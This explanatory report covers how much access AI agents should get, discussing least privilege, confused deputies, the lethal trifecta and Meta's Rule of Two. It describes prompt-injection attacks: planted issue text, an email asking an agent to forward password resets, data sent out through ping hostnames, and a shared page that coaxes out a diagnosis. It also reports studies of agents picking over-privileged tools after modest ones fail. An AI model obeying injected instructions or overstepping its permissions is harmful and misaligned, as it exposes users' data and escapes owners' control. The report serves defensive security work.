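# Giving AI systems access to information and control systems: how much, and on what basis

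## What it means to give an AI access

An AI system's access is whatever it can read, change or operate, directly or through tools and accounts. Language models began by answering in text, and many now do work on other people's computers, including reading mail, changing files, paying bills and starting machines. Someone has to decide how much access to give them, whether that is a person connecting an assistant to a mailbox or the staff who run a power plant. Organisations have long made similar decisions about employees and ordinary software. An AI system differs from ordinary software in that it chooses its own steps, and anyone who can put text in front of it may be able to influence those choices.

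Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Each project's code is kept in a repository, and people report bugs or request features in short posts called issues. The user asks the assistant to summarise the open issues of one repository, which requires two read-only tools. But the user has connected it with a common kind of token, a string of characters that works much like a password, and this token gives the assistant about 40 tools. Sixteen of them can make changes, and the full set works on every repository the user can access.

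In the paper's worked example the user works with 50 repositories, 48 of them private. Forty tools across 50 repositories make some 2,000 pairings of a tool with a place to use it, and about 800 of those can change something. The task needs two. (The large figures are rough upper limits, since a few tools, such as the one that fetches the user's own profile, do not act on a repository at all.)

The user need not have been careless. GitHub warns in *Managing your personal access tokens* that a "classic" token, the kind in this example, reaches every repository its owner can reach. It recommends a newer "fine-grained" token, which the owner can limit to chosen repositories and operations. But the user cannot use a fine-grained token to contribute to a public project they don't belong to, or to cover several organisations at once. A narrow token also fits only one task. As Parkinson and colleagues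 point out, the user's next request may be to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and the one after that may concern another repository.

### Agents, permissions, credentials and effective authority

There is no generally agreed definition of an *agent*. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists common features: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. On that basis, an agent is an AI model connected to tools that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal. The coding assistant is an agent because it chooses for itself which tool to use first.

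A *permission* is one allowed operation on one resource. Reading the issues of a given repository is one permission, and changing its code is another. A *credential* is a password, key or token that lets its holder use a set of permissions. GitHub's systems, for example, check the token, so whoever has it can do what its owner can do, within the limits the owner set when creating the token.

An agent's list of tools can overstate or understate its permissions. The assistant reaches GitHub through a server program that GitHub publishes. GitHub (2026) explained in January that this program hides the tools a classic token does not cover, but with a fine-grained token it shows every tool and GitHub's systems refuse the forbidden calls. The agent may then see dozens of tools and be unable to use most of them.

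Underestimating an agent's access is a worse error than overestimating it. In the server's documentation of June 2026, GitHub (2026) suggests that users keep the token in a setting on their own computer or in a small text file. If the agent can also run commands on that computer and open that file, it can use the token without any of the server's tools, so switching tools off does not reduce its access.

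This is why *effective authority* matters more than any list. An agent's effective authority is everything it can cause to happen, including through other programs and any credentials it can reach. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) illustrates the idea with two users. Alice has permission to read a file and Bob does not, but if Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read it. In Karp's (2026) example, a user has permission to call a service that updates a database in response, so the user has authority to change the database. Many projects on GitHub automatically run tests or publish software whenever their code changes, so an agent with permission to change the code can also trigger the tests or publish the software.

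Ordinary programs have excessive authority too. Miller and Shapiro give the example of Solitaire, which needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game. On common operating systems, it runs with all its user's authority and could search the user's email for information to sell without breaking any of the system's rules. People accept this, presumably because a card game from a reputable maker does the same few things every day. An agent's actions depend on the request and on whatever it reads along the way, which makes unused authority harder to ignore.

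Measuring effective authority is hard. Parkinson and colleagues propose a component that issues all of an agent's credentials and keeps count of them, but they concede that it can count only what it has issued. It misses credentials already stored inside tools and tokens that a tool's server has kept from earlier. The researchers leave how to account for authority soundly as an open research question.

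### Reading, acting in someone's name, operating machines

Access comes in three broad kinds, and GitHub's server offers some of each. One group of tools lets an agent read an issue, a file or the history of a change. Reading alters nothing, but once an agent has passed on what it read, nobody can take that information back.

Another group lets the agent act in its user's name. It can comment on an issue or open a pull request, which is a proposal to change a project's code. Because the agent uses its user's token, other people see the comment under the user's name and will reasonably assume the user wrote it. The risk is greater when the name carries more authority. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with cyber security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical company that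 lets an agent handle purchasing. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, and approves payments. The company notices late because the payments come from a trusted identity and the records look legitimate.

The third kind is operating machines. GitHub's server has a tool that starts a workflow, an automated job that may build, test or publish software. The June version's default tools don't include it, though the token in the example has the scope it requires. Workflows run on computers and mostly affect other computers, but IMDA also lists controlling devices among the things agents do through tools. If the device is a pump or a robot arm, a mistake has physical consequences.

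Some grants of access include all three kinds at once. A "computer use" agent's main tool is a computer with a screen, a keyboard and a browser, and it can take any action there that a person could. Its owner never sees a long list of tools that might raise concern. Any limits on the agent come from which accounts are open on that computer.

### Access, capability and autonomy

People who call an AI system "powerful" may mean its capability, its access or its autonomy. Capability is how well the model does tasks such as writing code or planning. Access is the information and systems it can use. Autonomy is how long it acts without a person checking.

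*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as separate from an agent's model and tools. It describes one agent handling the same request at five levels of autonomy. The model, tools and computer stay the same, and only the user's role changes. IMDA's similar scale runs from a person approving every action to the agent completing the whole task, with a possible audit afterwards. The developer chooses the level, and a stronger model does not require a higher one.

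Access is likewise distinct from autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the two as independent scales, using "agency" to mean what a system can perceive and affect. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), an assessment of an agent's capability informs but does not determine how much autonomy to allow it. Evaluators still mix up capability and autonomy. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

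Three invented cases show each property high while the other two are low:

- High capability: one of the strongest models available answers questions in a chat window with no tools attached. It could write a program to reorganise a company's accounts, but it cannot touch the accounts, and a person reads each answer before anything happens.
- High access: a small, outdated model helps a clerk rename files, and whoever set it up used the administrator's credential. The model can barely manage the file names, and the clerk confirms each change. The credential nevertheless covers every file in the firm.
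- High autonomy: an equally weak model sorts pictures from a wildlife camera into "animal" and "no animal", unattended, for months. It can read one folder and write to one list.

A designer can set the three separately, but they interact once the agent is running. If the clerk stops looking, the renaming model needs no skill to do harm, because deleting a folder is easy. Greater capability can also increase the agent's effective authority. A stronger model may find the token in the text file, or work out that a change to the code will start a machine, where a weaker one would have missed both. An owner who swaps in a better model without changing any permissions may therefore have widened what the agent can cause. The more autonomy the agent has, the longer a mistake can run before anyone sees it.

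### Prompt injection

A language model receives both its user's request and the material it works on as text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts of that text are instructions to follow. In a *prompt injection*, someone exploits this weakness by putting instructions into material that an AI reads, and the AI follows them as if its user had given them. Suppose one issue in the repository is a complaint about a broken button that ends with an instruction for any assistant summarising the page to finish with a pancake recipe. A user who asks for a summary then gets one with a pancake recipe at the end. The person who wrote the instruction needed no password, since strangers can usually post issues on a public project.

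Malicious instructions can reach an agent by the same route. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which an instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token that could read only that public repository would have prevented this. GitHub (2025) has since offered an optional mode that stops an agent from reading issues written by people who aren't allowed to change the project's code. This blocks many strangers' instructions, but also their bug reports, which the user may have wanted in the summary.

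### How much access, and on what basis

Anyone connecting an agent has to decide how much access it gets, meaning which operations it can perform, on which resources, and for how long. One answer is the rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its task needs. The basis for granting access is a separate question, and refers to the owner's reason for thinking the grant acceptable.

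Two users of the coding assistant might give it access for different reasons. One gives it the classic token because the assistant has worked for six months without trouble. Her basis is confidence in the system, which could also come from tests or from knowing how its makers built it. The other gives it a read-only token for one public repository after considering the worst-case loss, which is the most damage an agent could do with its access before someone stopped it. Even if text written by a stranger took complete control of the assistant, the token would expose only what was already public, though he might get a bad summary. His basis is a limit on the damage, which doesn't require him to have an opinion about whether the assistant is reliable.

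Official advice draws on both. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to give an agent restricted access at first and widen it in phases as operators learn its limits, which is a way of building confidence. They also want agents isolated to limit how far a failure spreads. For now, they advise against giving agents broad or unrestricted access and say to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

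The two bases overlap, because relying on a bound requires confidence in whatever enforces it. Parkinson and colleagues treat the model and everything it reads as potentially hostile, and design limits that are supposed to hold "whatever the model does". Their guarantees still assume that the component issuing credentials works, and that every route by which the agent can act passes through it. Confidence in whatever enforces a bound may be easier to establish than confidence in the model. Miller and Shapiro relied on simple programs, often small enough to analyse, to restrain other programs. Nobody can yet analyse a large language model in that way, so confidence in the model has to rest largely on watching what it does, and the Australian Signals Directorate cautions that agents may behave differently under evaluation.

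Limiting access may also not be enough to limit harm. Parkinson and colleagues propose restricting how much extra authority an agent holds and for how long, but an agent can disclose information in seconds, well before a time limit expires. For operations whose misuse can't be undone, they would forbid access or require approval for each use.

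## Giving an AI only what its task needs

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a list of principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A program that cannot delete a file won't delete it by mistake, and someone who takes over the program can't use it to delete the file. Least privilege depends on two other principles on the list. A system should refuse whatever nobody has expressly allowed, and it should check every access, not only the first.

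"The job" could mean a single task or a person's whole post. Ideally, permissions would match the task, but most organisations settled for matching them to the post. An administrator defines a role, such as accounts clerk, attaches permissions to it and assigns people to it. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, attributes this compromise to labour. Changing a person's permissions for each task takes time and coordination, and a clerk with thirty small tasks a day would spend much of the day waiting. The role therefore includes every permission its holder might need, and the clerk keeps them all the time.

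This leaves much authority unused. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of several cloud services, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study of 447,000 automated jobs on GitHub, 99.8% of which had more authority than they needed. They say the excess persists because its holders hardly ever use it.

Agents disrupt this arrangement in two ways. They are more likely than employees to use the spare authority, as experiments described below show. Their tasks also arrive as text that software can read, so a program could work out the permissions for each task in well under a second. Noyan concludes that in this one respect an agent is easier to govern than an employee.

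After a conference in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes, restated the principle of least privilege for AI agents. They say an agent should get only the minimum access it needs for its current task and context, and that this minimum changes with the task. An agent that needs more must get express authorisation and cannot rely on what its owner allowed at installation. They describe the principle as a baseline requirement, though not yet an enforceable regulation.

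Permissions that change are useful only if something rechecks them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical company whose agent sorts customer support requests and looks up accounts. The company checks the agent's permissions once, when the system starts. An attacker later takes over a scheduling component that the agent uses, and the agent keeps relying on the stored approval to call sensitive account functions. From there the attacker reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions at each request would have given the company a chance to refuse it.

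### Whose authority an agent carries

An agent can borrow its user's authority, have its own, or be limited to what both of them hold.

Borrowing the user's access is the simplest option, and the coding assistant with the GitHub token works this way. The agent is limited to what its user could do, but that is usually far more than the user wants it to do, and the records may not show which of them acted. Michael Scott, head of security at Immuta, a company that sells data-access controls, argues against borrowing in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. He says an agent deserves less trust than the person it works for because it may find ways to do a task that nobody had in mind when granting the permissions. He has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but he also raises a practical difficulty that doesn't depend on it,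 which is that one agent may serve several employees with different permissions.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to have its own identity and cryptographic keys. The owner can then give the agent fewer permissions than any of its users have, see in the records what it did, and revoke its access without locking anyone else out. The drawback is that the agent may have permissions that the person making a request does not.

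Limiting an agent to the permissions that both it and its user have prevents either from gaining access through the other. Suppose Ana in personnel may read and change everyone's salary, Ben may read only his own, and the agent may read all salaries but change none. The agent can then read any salary for Ana, but only Ben's own for Ben. Nobody can change a salary through the agent, so Ana has to make changes herself.

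Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that neither a user's request nor an organisation's decision to connect a tool is enough to authorise an action. A user may ask for something the organisation forbids, and an organisation may connect a tool that this particular user has no right to use. In their scheme, authority starts with a person and should only shrink as it passes to an agent, then to any helper agents, and finally to a tool. They would decide whether to allow an action at the moment the agent calls the tool, when the person, the task and the exact operation are all known. They would not rely on a valid credential alone, because it shows who is calling but not whether this person delegated this action.

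### The confused deputy

Security engineers have a name for an agent that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. They call it a confused deputy, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. The purchasing agent mentioned earlier, from the guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, becomes one as follows:

1. A company puts an agent in charge of approving purchases and writing to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start.
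2. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output and stop questioning it.
3. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses.
4. The attacker sends the agent carefully worded requests. An ordinary user could not change a contract or approve a payment, but the agent can, and it does.
5. The company's systems see a trusted agent doing something it has permission to do, and no alarm goes off.

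Every check in the story is correct, but none establishes whether the person behind the request is allowed to approve payments. The payment system confirms only that the agent has that permission.

Least privilege helps only partly here. The company could have kept the agent out of most of its email and contracts, but the agent needed the power to approve payments because its job is to approve purchases. So the company also needs to check each payment request, for example by matching it to an order from someone entitled to place one.

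The same guidance gives another example in which narrower permissions would have been enough. An agent installs security updates on company computers, and its owner has let it write almost anywhere in their file systems. An employee from outside the IT group asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", records that an investigator would want. The agent does both. It doesn't need permission to delete logs in order to install updates, so the owner could have withheld that permission.

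Allowing the agent to do only what both it and the user are permitted to do would also have saved the records. But it would have blocked the update too if the employee had no right to install software on other people's computers. Many useful services do things for people that those people aren't allowed to do directly. For example, an expenses agent pays refunds on behalf of staff who have no access to the company's bank account. For such services, the owner has to grant a narrower right, to ask for a given action within set limits, and then enforce those limits.

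Basing permissions on any combination of identities also leaves a gap, because when a stranger's text hijacks an agent, the user may be fully entitled to access everything the stranger wants. In the GitHub attack described earlier, both the user and the agent had the right to read the private repositories, but reading them was not part of the task.

### Permissions that combine

Step 2 of the purchasing story illustrates a weakness of reviewing permissions one agent at a time. Suppose one agent is allowed to edit supplier records and another uses them to pay suppliers. Neither permission looks alarming, but whoever controls the first agent can influence where the money goes. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that least privilege is insufficient for this reason and proposes a way to find such pairs before the agents run.

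Parisel arranges the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top, divisions below it and teams below those. The distance between two different resources is 2<sup>−(2D+1)</sup>, where D is the depth of the smallest unit containing both. Two resources are 1/2 apart if they share only the whole company (D = 0), 1/8 apart if they share a division (D = 1) and 1/32 apart if they share a team (D = 2). A multiplier between 1 and 2 raises the figure for sensitive resources.

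An arrow then runs from agent A to agent B if two conditions hold. First, A can write something that B can read, or the two can exchange messages. Second, the greatest distance between the resources involved is at least a threshold that the company picks. For review purposes, an agent's reach includes the permissions of every agent it can get to by following arrows.

This proposal is theoretical and has not been tested in the field. An arrow marks a connection worth examining, but Parisel says it does not show that data ever flows that way. The choice of threshold matters a lot, because in a company where most agents can message each other, a low one would connect nearly everything and would not help reviewers narrow down what to examine.

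### Predicting what a task needs

Noyan has tested whether software can work out a task's permissions in advance. The test uses an invented company, TechCorp, with six departments and a written policy describing their work. Its analysts, for instance, occasionally fetch data from the web to add to internal reports. The dataset contains 600 tasks that staff might give an agent, each labelled with the permissions it needs from a set of 15, which includes reading a database and sending email outside the company. A language model produced the labels from the policy. Independent expert labelling agreed with them almost perfectly, scoring 0.967 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

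An agent in this design gets a permission only if three layers all allow it. The first is the familiar role, which sets a fixed limit for each department. The second is a classifier, a small language model that reads the task and predicts which permissions it needs. The third is a set of rules against dangerous combinations of permissions.

Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the tasks, which took about fourteen minutes on one graphics processor, and kept 100 for the test. The classifier gives each permission a confidence between 0 and 1. In the recommended setting, the required confidence rises with the permission's risk level, from 0.4 for the lowest to 0.6 for the middle and 0.8 for the highest.

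To measure exposure, Noyan gives each permission 3, 2 or 1 points according to its risk. Four permissions are worth 3 points, eight are worth 2 and three are worth 1, so an agent with all fifteen has 31 points. Each arrangement's score is the share of those 31 points that it removes, averaged over the test tasks.

| Limits applied | Exposure removed | Tasks that lost a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
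| Role limits only | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier only | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role limits and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| Both, plus the rules on combinations | 84.4% | 23% |

The comparison with granting all fifteen permissions slightly overstates the system's benefit, since many firms already limit permissions by role. But the classifier still removed 78.3% of the exposure that remained under role limits.

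Noyan points out that the exposure score counts every permission removed, whether or not the task needed it, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. The gain from 84.2% to 84.4% in the table comes entirely from two tasks that lost something they needed. The middle column therefore means little without the column beside it.

The classifier's score was close to the best possible, but it refused too much. It left the average task with about 4.9 points of exposure, of which only about 0.5 was excess. The other 4.4 points came from permissions the tasks required, so even a perfect classifier could not have removed more than about 86% of the exposure.

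Before running the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for using the system to block real work. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lose a permission they needed, and precision (the share of granted permissions that were correct, averaged across the permission types) had to reach 0.90. The recommended setting had a precision of 0.915, but 21% of tasks lost a permission they needed. None of the six settings Noyan tried met both conditions. Even with the most generous one, 16% of tasks lost a needed permission, and precision fell to 0.832. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that Noyan gave six examples instead of special training, only 11% of tasks lost a needed permission at its main setting, but 42% got at least one permission too many.

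A task that loses a permission it needs either fails or stops to ask a person for it. An office where one request in five stalls will soon look for a way to turn the classifier off. Noyan suggests a milder mode in which the system records excess permissions without blocking them. This keeps work from stalling but leaves the excess access in place.

Better classifiers may not solve the problem, because a classifier can only grant or withhold a whole permission. Permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the remaining excess risk by itself, because it covers both harmless and confidential tables. Noyan proposes dividing such permissions more finely. In one small but encouraging trial, using a fixed list of approved cases to decide when to allow outside email cut failures from 21% to 18% and raised precision to 0.940.

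Coarse permissions also caused the rules against certain combinations of permissions to block legitimate tasks. One rule forbids reading an uploaded file together with making web requests, since an agent with both permissions could send a document's contents anywhere. When the classifier worked, these rules never triggered. Without it, they removed between 11.5% and 13.6% of the exposure in three departments, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two forbidden permissions, but the department's role included both. Noyan concludes that such rules should apply when an agent tries to use the second permission, and leaves testing this for later.

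The experiment has limits that matter when quoting the 84.4%. No agent did any work in it, and nobody attacked the system. All 600 tasks are legitimate, and Noyan accepts that the classifier would grant too much access if an attacker had tampered with the task description. The training and test tasks come from the same six departments, so the classifier may partly have memorised patterns specific to them. With only 100 test tasks, the measured failure rate of 21% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 30%. Real requests are also likely to be vaguer than prompts written around a company policy. The result is decent evidence that software can predict what well-described tasks need, but much weaker evidence of how the system would perform against someone trying to fool it.

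### Agents that pick the stronger tool

Even a well-chosen set of permissions can offer several ways to do the same thing. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested which way agents go. They built 544 simulated scenarios, each with a task and six tools. Three tools have modest privileges and three have greater ones, and any of the six can complete the task alone. Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, and then human reviewers checked this, because choosing a powerful tool would be reasonable if the modest ones didn't work. (GPT-5.2 was also one of the models tested.)

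*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one scenario in full. The agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. It can use the ordinary personnel system, which validates the change, notifies people and keeps a record. It can also write directly to the employee database, skipping the validation, or use master credentials to change every company directory at once.

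In the test, the first call to each modest tool fails with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, while the powerful tools always work. Yang and colleagues count a choice as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying every modest one.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, did it in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each did it in fewer than 10%. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since a Qwen model about fifty times larger was also among the six. Models most often took administrator powers or bypassed a safety check, and least often chose a tool that affected more people or systems than necessary.

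When modest tools failed, even the better models turned to powerful ones more often. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but it moved to one after trying a single modest tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. The errors were temporary and a second attempt would have succeeded, although a person facing a broken system might also use the administrator's password. The measure is lenient, because moving to a powerful tool no longer counted against an agent once it had tried all three modest ones, even though all three would have worked on a second call.

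The scenarios are artificial, with errors planted in every one, so the percentages don't predict how often an agent in an ordinary office would overreach. Newer models have since appeared. The finding about the effect of failure probably carries over best, because real systems do break down and a persistent agent will look for another way.

Instructing an agent to prefer low privilege helps somewhat, but Yang and colleagues found that the effect was limited once tools started failing, and that additional training worked better. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tried labelling each tool with its privileges and a cost from 1 to 10. On the same scenarios, this reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. Labels in the same format that showed response times did not, so the reduction came from the labels' content rather than their format. On most models, though, the labels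 mainly delayed the agent's choice of a powerful tool until it had tried the less powerful ones. Combining labels with an instruction worked better, and in the best-performing case raised the share of tasks completed without any powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. Nearly half of the tasks were still left unfinished or were finished with more authority than they needed.

The researchers call the labels a complement to enforcement, which seems right. An owner who is sure a task doesn't require the master credentials should remove them rather than rely on the agent not to use them.

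### When nobody knows what a task will need

The owner is often not sure what access a task needs. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, contrast agents with phone apps. An app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it requires and an analyst can compare the list with the code. An agent starts from a sentence describing the task and works out what to do as it goes.

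Some requests are precise enough to show what access an agent needs. In one example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a site similar to GitHub, saying that the work is finished. The agent should be able to open that page and write in its comment box, and nothing else. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The permissions should change, but by now the agent's working memory may contain text written by strangers. Wiping the memory is safe, but the agent loses everything it has learned. Keeping it means deciding on new permissions with possibly hostile text in view.

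For other requests, nobody can say beforehand what minimum access the AI needs. An agent investigating why sales fell in March may need the sales database, the complaints inbox, or a supplier's contract, and which of these it needs becomes clear only after it starts looking. Parkinson and colleagues conclude in their paper on elastic privilege that a single fixed set of permissions will often exceed what any particular task requires.

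This is a good argument against demanding an exact minimum, but a much weaker one for giving an agent everything. Answering the sales question may require a lot of reading, but it gives the agent no reason to pay anyone, delete anything or send email outside the company. An owner can rule out those actions without knowing where the answer is. Noyan's results are consistent with this. Most of the exposure in the test came from plainly irrelevant permissions, and the classifier had difficulty with the rest.

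Another reply is to let permissions grow during the task, as the Singapore group recommends and as proposals for temporary authority that is later handed back would allow. But it is hard to know what to base each increase on. If the system relies on the agent's explanation of why it needs more permissions, that explanation may come from an attacker who has influenced the agent. Noyan's classifier avoids this by reading only the original task, before the agent has looked at anything, so it cannot respond to what the agent discovers. Nobody has yet shown how to combine the safety of fixing permissions before the agent meets untrusted text with the flexibility of adjusting them afterwards.

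Some designs have the agent write its plan as a short program, so that ordinary security tools can inspect it before it runs. Christodorescu and colleagues note that this assumes the agent's tools have clear meanings, such as "send this message". It works poorly for an agent that operates a browser by clicking, because a rule about clicks doesn't cover what the clicks do. One research system for browser agents therefore applies its rules to the requests the browser sends to websites. Writing such rules automatically from a user's sentence is still an open problem.

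Owners can also change the task to suit the permissions. A manager who wants to find out why sales fell and then write to the suppliers could split the work between two agents, one that investigates with read-only access to the database and another that sends the letters without access to it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separating agents by function, with strict controls on what passes between them. The controls matter because the handover is the kind of link that Parisel's arrows represent. If the investigating agent has read hostile instructions, its report may pass them on to the agent that can send mail.

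## What an AI is allowed to read

Splitting the sales investigation between two agents relies on the idea that an agent with read-only access can do little harm. This is true for the records themselves, since the agent can't pay anyone or delete a record. But anything it reads may end up in what it produces, such as a summary, a completed form or a note for another agent.

### How reading does harm

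An agent can disclose too much without anyone attacking it. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that serve several people at once, measured how often the systems passed on details they should have kept out of their work. They did so 1.6% of the time for personal details unrelated to the task, 35.9% for private details attached to evidence the task needed, and 53.0% for details that merely looked relevant. An agent drawing up a work rota will probably leave out a colleague's bank balance, but it may well mention why she is at the hospital on Thursdays.

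People can also coax information out of an agent. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented case in which Jane's agent holds Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife Emily wants it. An agent instructed to check for Mark's consent usually refuses a plain request. Emily instead sets up a shared page with a blank section for Jane's notes. The agent treats this as ordinary joint work and fills in the section without starting the consent check.

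Permissions usually cover individual records and don't account for what the records reveal together. A pharmacy receipt, a cancelled ski trip and a weekly calendar entry with only a street address each reveal little, but together they may point to an illness. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) found that agents could work out who someone was by combining details that identify nobody on their own. Investigators could always do this, but the effort it took protected people.

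An agent can also give a fact away without stating it. In another of the tests by Shim and colleagues, Emily posts true and false statements about Mark and asks the agent to clean up the page. The agent refuses to delete the true ones, which reveals which they are. *InferPriv* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of leak, counts a reply as a leak if the recipient can work out a sensitive fact from it. Because a recipient might guess correctly anyway, it also compares these replies with ones the assistant writes without that fact in its memory.

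Reading also exposes the agent to prompt injection. Anyone who knows an email address can send text to the assistant that reads the mailbox. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, imagines an email telling his assistant that he wants it to forward his password-reset messages to the sender and then delete them. Such attacks seem to be easier when the user's request is vague. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates attacks to test agents' defences, tried them on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash doing banking tasks. They succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user had left the choice of action open and 13.9% when the user had specified everything, though the groups were small.

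Some attacks work without giving the agent an instruction. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account number, so an agent that pays it sends money to the attacker while doing exactly what its user asked.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", gives the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Stealing data by prompt injection takes all three, so removing any one of them prevents the theft:

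- Without private data, a hijacked agent has nothing worth stealing.
- Without untrusted content, the attacker has no way to give it instructions.
- Without an outside channel, the agent may obey and collect the data, but the attacker never receives it.

An agent with only two can still cause other kinds of harm. An agent with no outside channel can still give its owner a false summary, and one that reads only trusted material can still tell the wrong colleague about the hospital.

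The outside channel is the easiest part to overlook, because an agent can have one without any tool for sending messages. When it fetches a web page or loads an image, it sends a request to another computer, and it can put stolen text in the address it requests. A browsing tool that its makers describe as read-only can therefore also send data out. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a coding agent that needed approval for many commands that could contact unknown computers, but not for ping, which checks whether a computer is reachable. An attacker could extract passwords by putting them in the name of the computer to be checked.

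One tool can supply the whole trifecta. A mailbox holds private data, accepts text from strangers and sends mail.

None of this would matter much if models could reliably ignore hostile instructions, and they are getting better at it. Shim and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that its GPT-5.6 Sol had a sixth as many prompt-injection failures as a production model from four months earlier. But defences often do worse against attackers who adapt to them. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) describes how 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tailored attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of these defences had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. Models have improved since then, but even a low failure rate leaves a risk, because an attacker can send a thousand emails and needs only one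 to work.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrusted input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

A session lasts until the agent's context, the text it is working from, is cleared. If a task needs all three properties in one session, a person or some other reliable check must supervise the agent. Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that an attacker tries to hijack with a spam message.

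| Properties kept | How the assistant works | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | Reads mail only from senders its owner trusts, and replies freely | Summarise or answer mail from strangers, such as new customers |
| A and C | Reads strangers' mail and replies, with no access to private data | Use the owner's inbox, contacts or calendar |
| A and B | Reads the whole inbox, but writes only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft | Answer a stranger without supervision |

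An assistant that keeps B and C can't sort an ordinary inbox, because much of the mail comes from people the owner doesn't know. The filter also has to account for who wrote the text, since a trusted friend may forward a stranger's message. Keeping A and C suits a public enquiries address, where the assistant can answer from published information, but hardly anyone's personal mail. Most owners would probably choose A and B and put up with checking drafts. But under the rule's wording, deleting a message is also a change, so the assistant would need approval for that too. It also couldn't open links freely. Meta suggests barring a similar travel assistant from visiting web addresses it has composed itself.

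An agent can switch from one pair of capabilities to another during a session if the switch blocks the attacker's route. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet, then permanently loses its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. A hostile instruction may still be in its context, but the agent can no longer send anything out.

Willison welcomed the rule for covering harmful changes as well as theft, but objected that Meta's diagram labelled the pair A and C "safe". A stranger who controls an agent that can change things may do damage even if the agent holds no secrets. Meta says that its rule supplements least privilege and does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, so it is best read as a minimum requirement.

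### Why revoking access is not enough

Suppose Ana lets an agent read the company's salary file in the morning and withdraws the permission at noon. The agent can't open the file again, but the salaries it has read are still in its context. If it gets permission at one o'clock to send external email, it can send those salaries outside the company.

For this reason, Parkinson and colleagues propose attaching "sticky" properties to a session. Once an agent has been able to read sensitive data, the session stays marked until someone discards the context, even if the permission has lapsed. The agent can't clear the mark by asking for a new session, and any helper agents inherit it. The researchers call this an approximation. It assumes that memory and temporary copies disappear with the session, and it can't track data the agent has already passed to someone else.

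Many assistants now keep a memory between sessions, so withdrawing access may not undo its effects. In an example by Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember its details. On Tuesday the user asks it to pay the invoice they discussed. By then an attacker's account number is in the agent's notes, and cutting off access to the mailbox on Monday night would not have removed it. An owner who wants to undo a grant of access therefore has to withdraw the permission and also find and delete what the agent kept.

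Governments faced a similar problem with classified documents, since an officer can't forget a secret on request. In 1973 David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula published a model of the US military's rules for computers that held documents at several levels of secrecy. It has two main rules:

- No reading up: a user or program may not read anything above its own level.
- No writing down: it may not write to anything below its own level.

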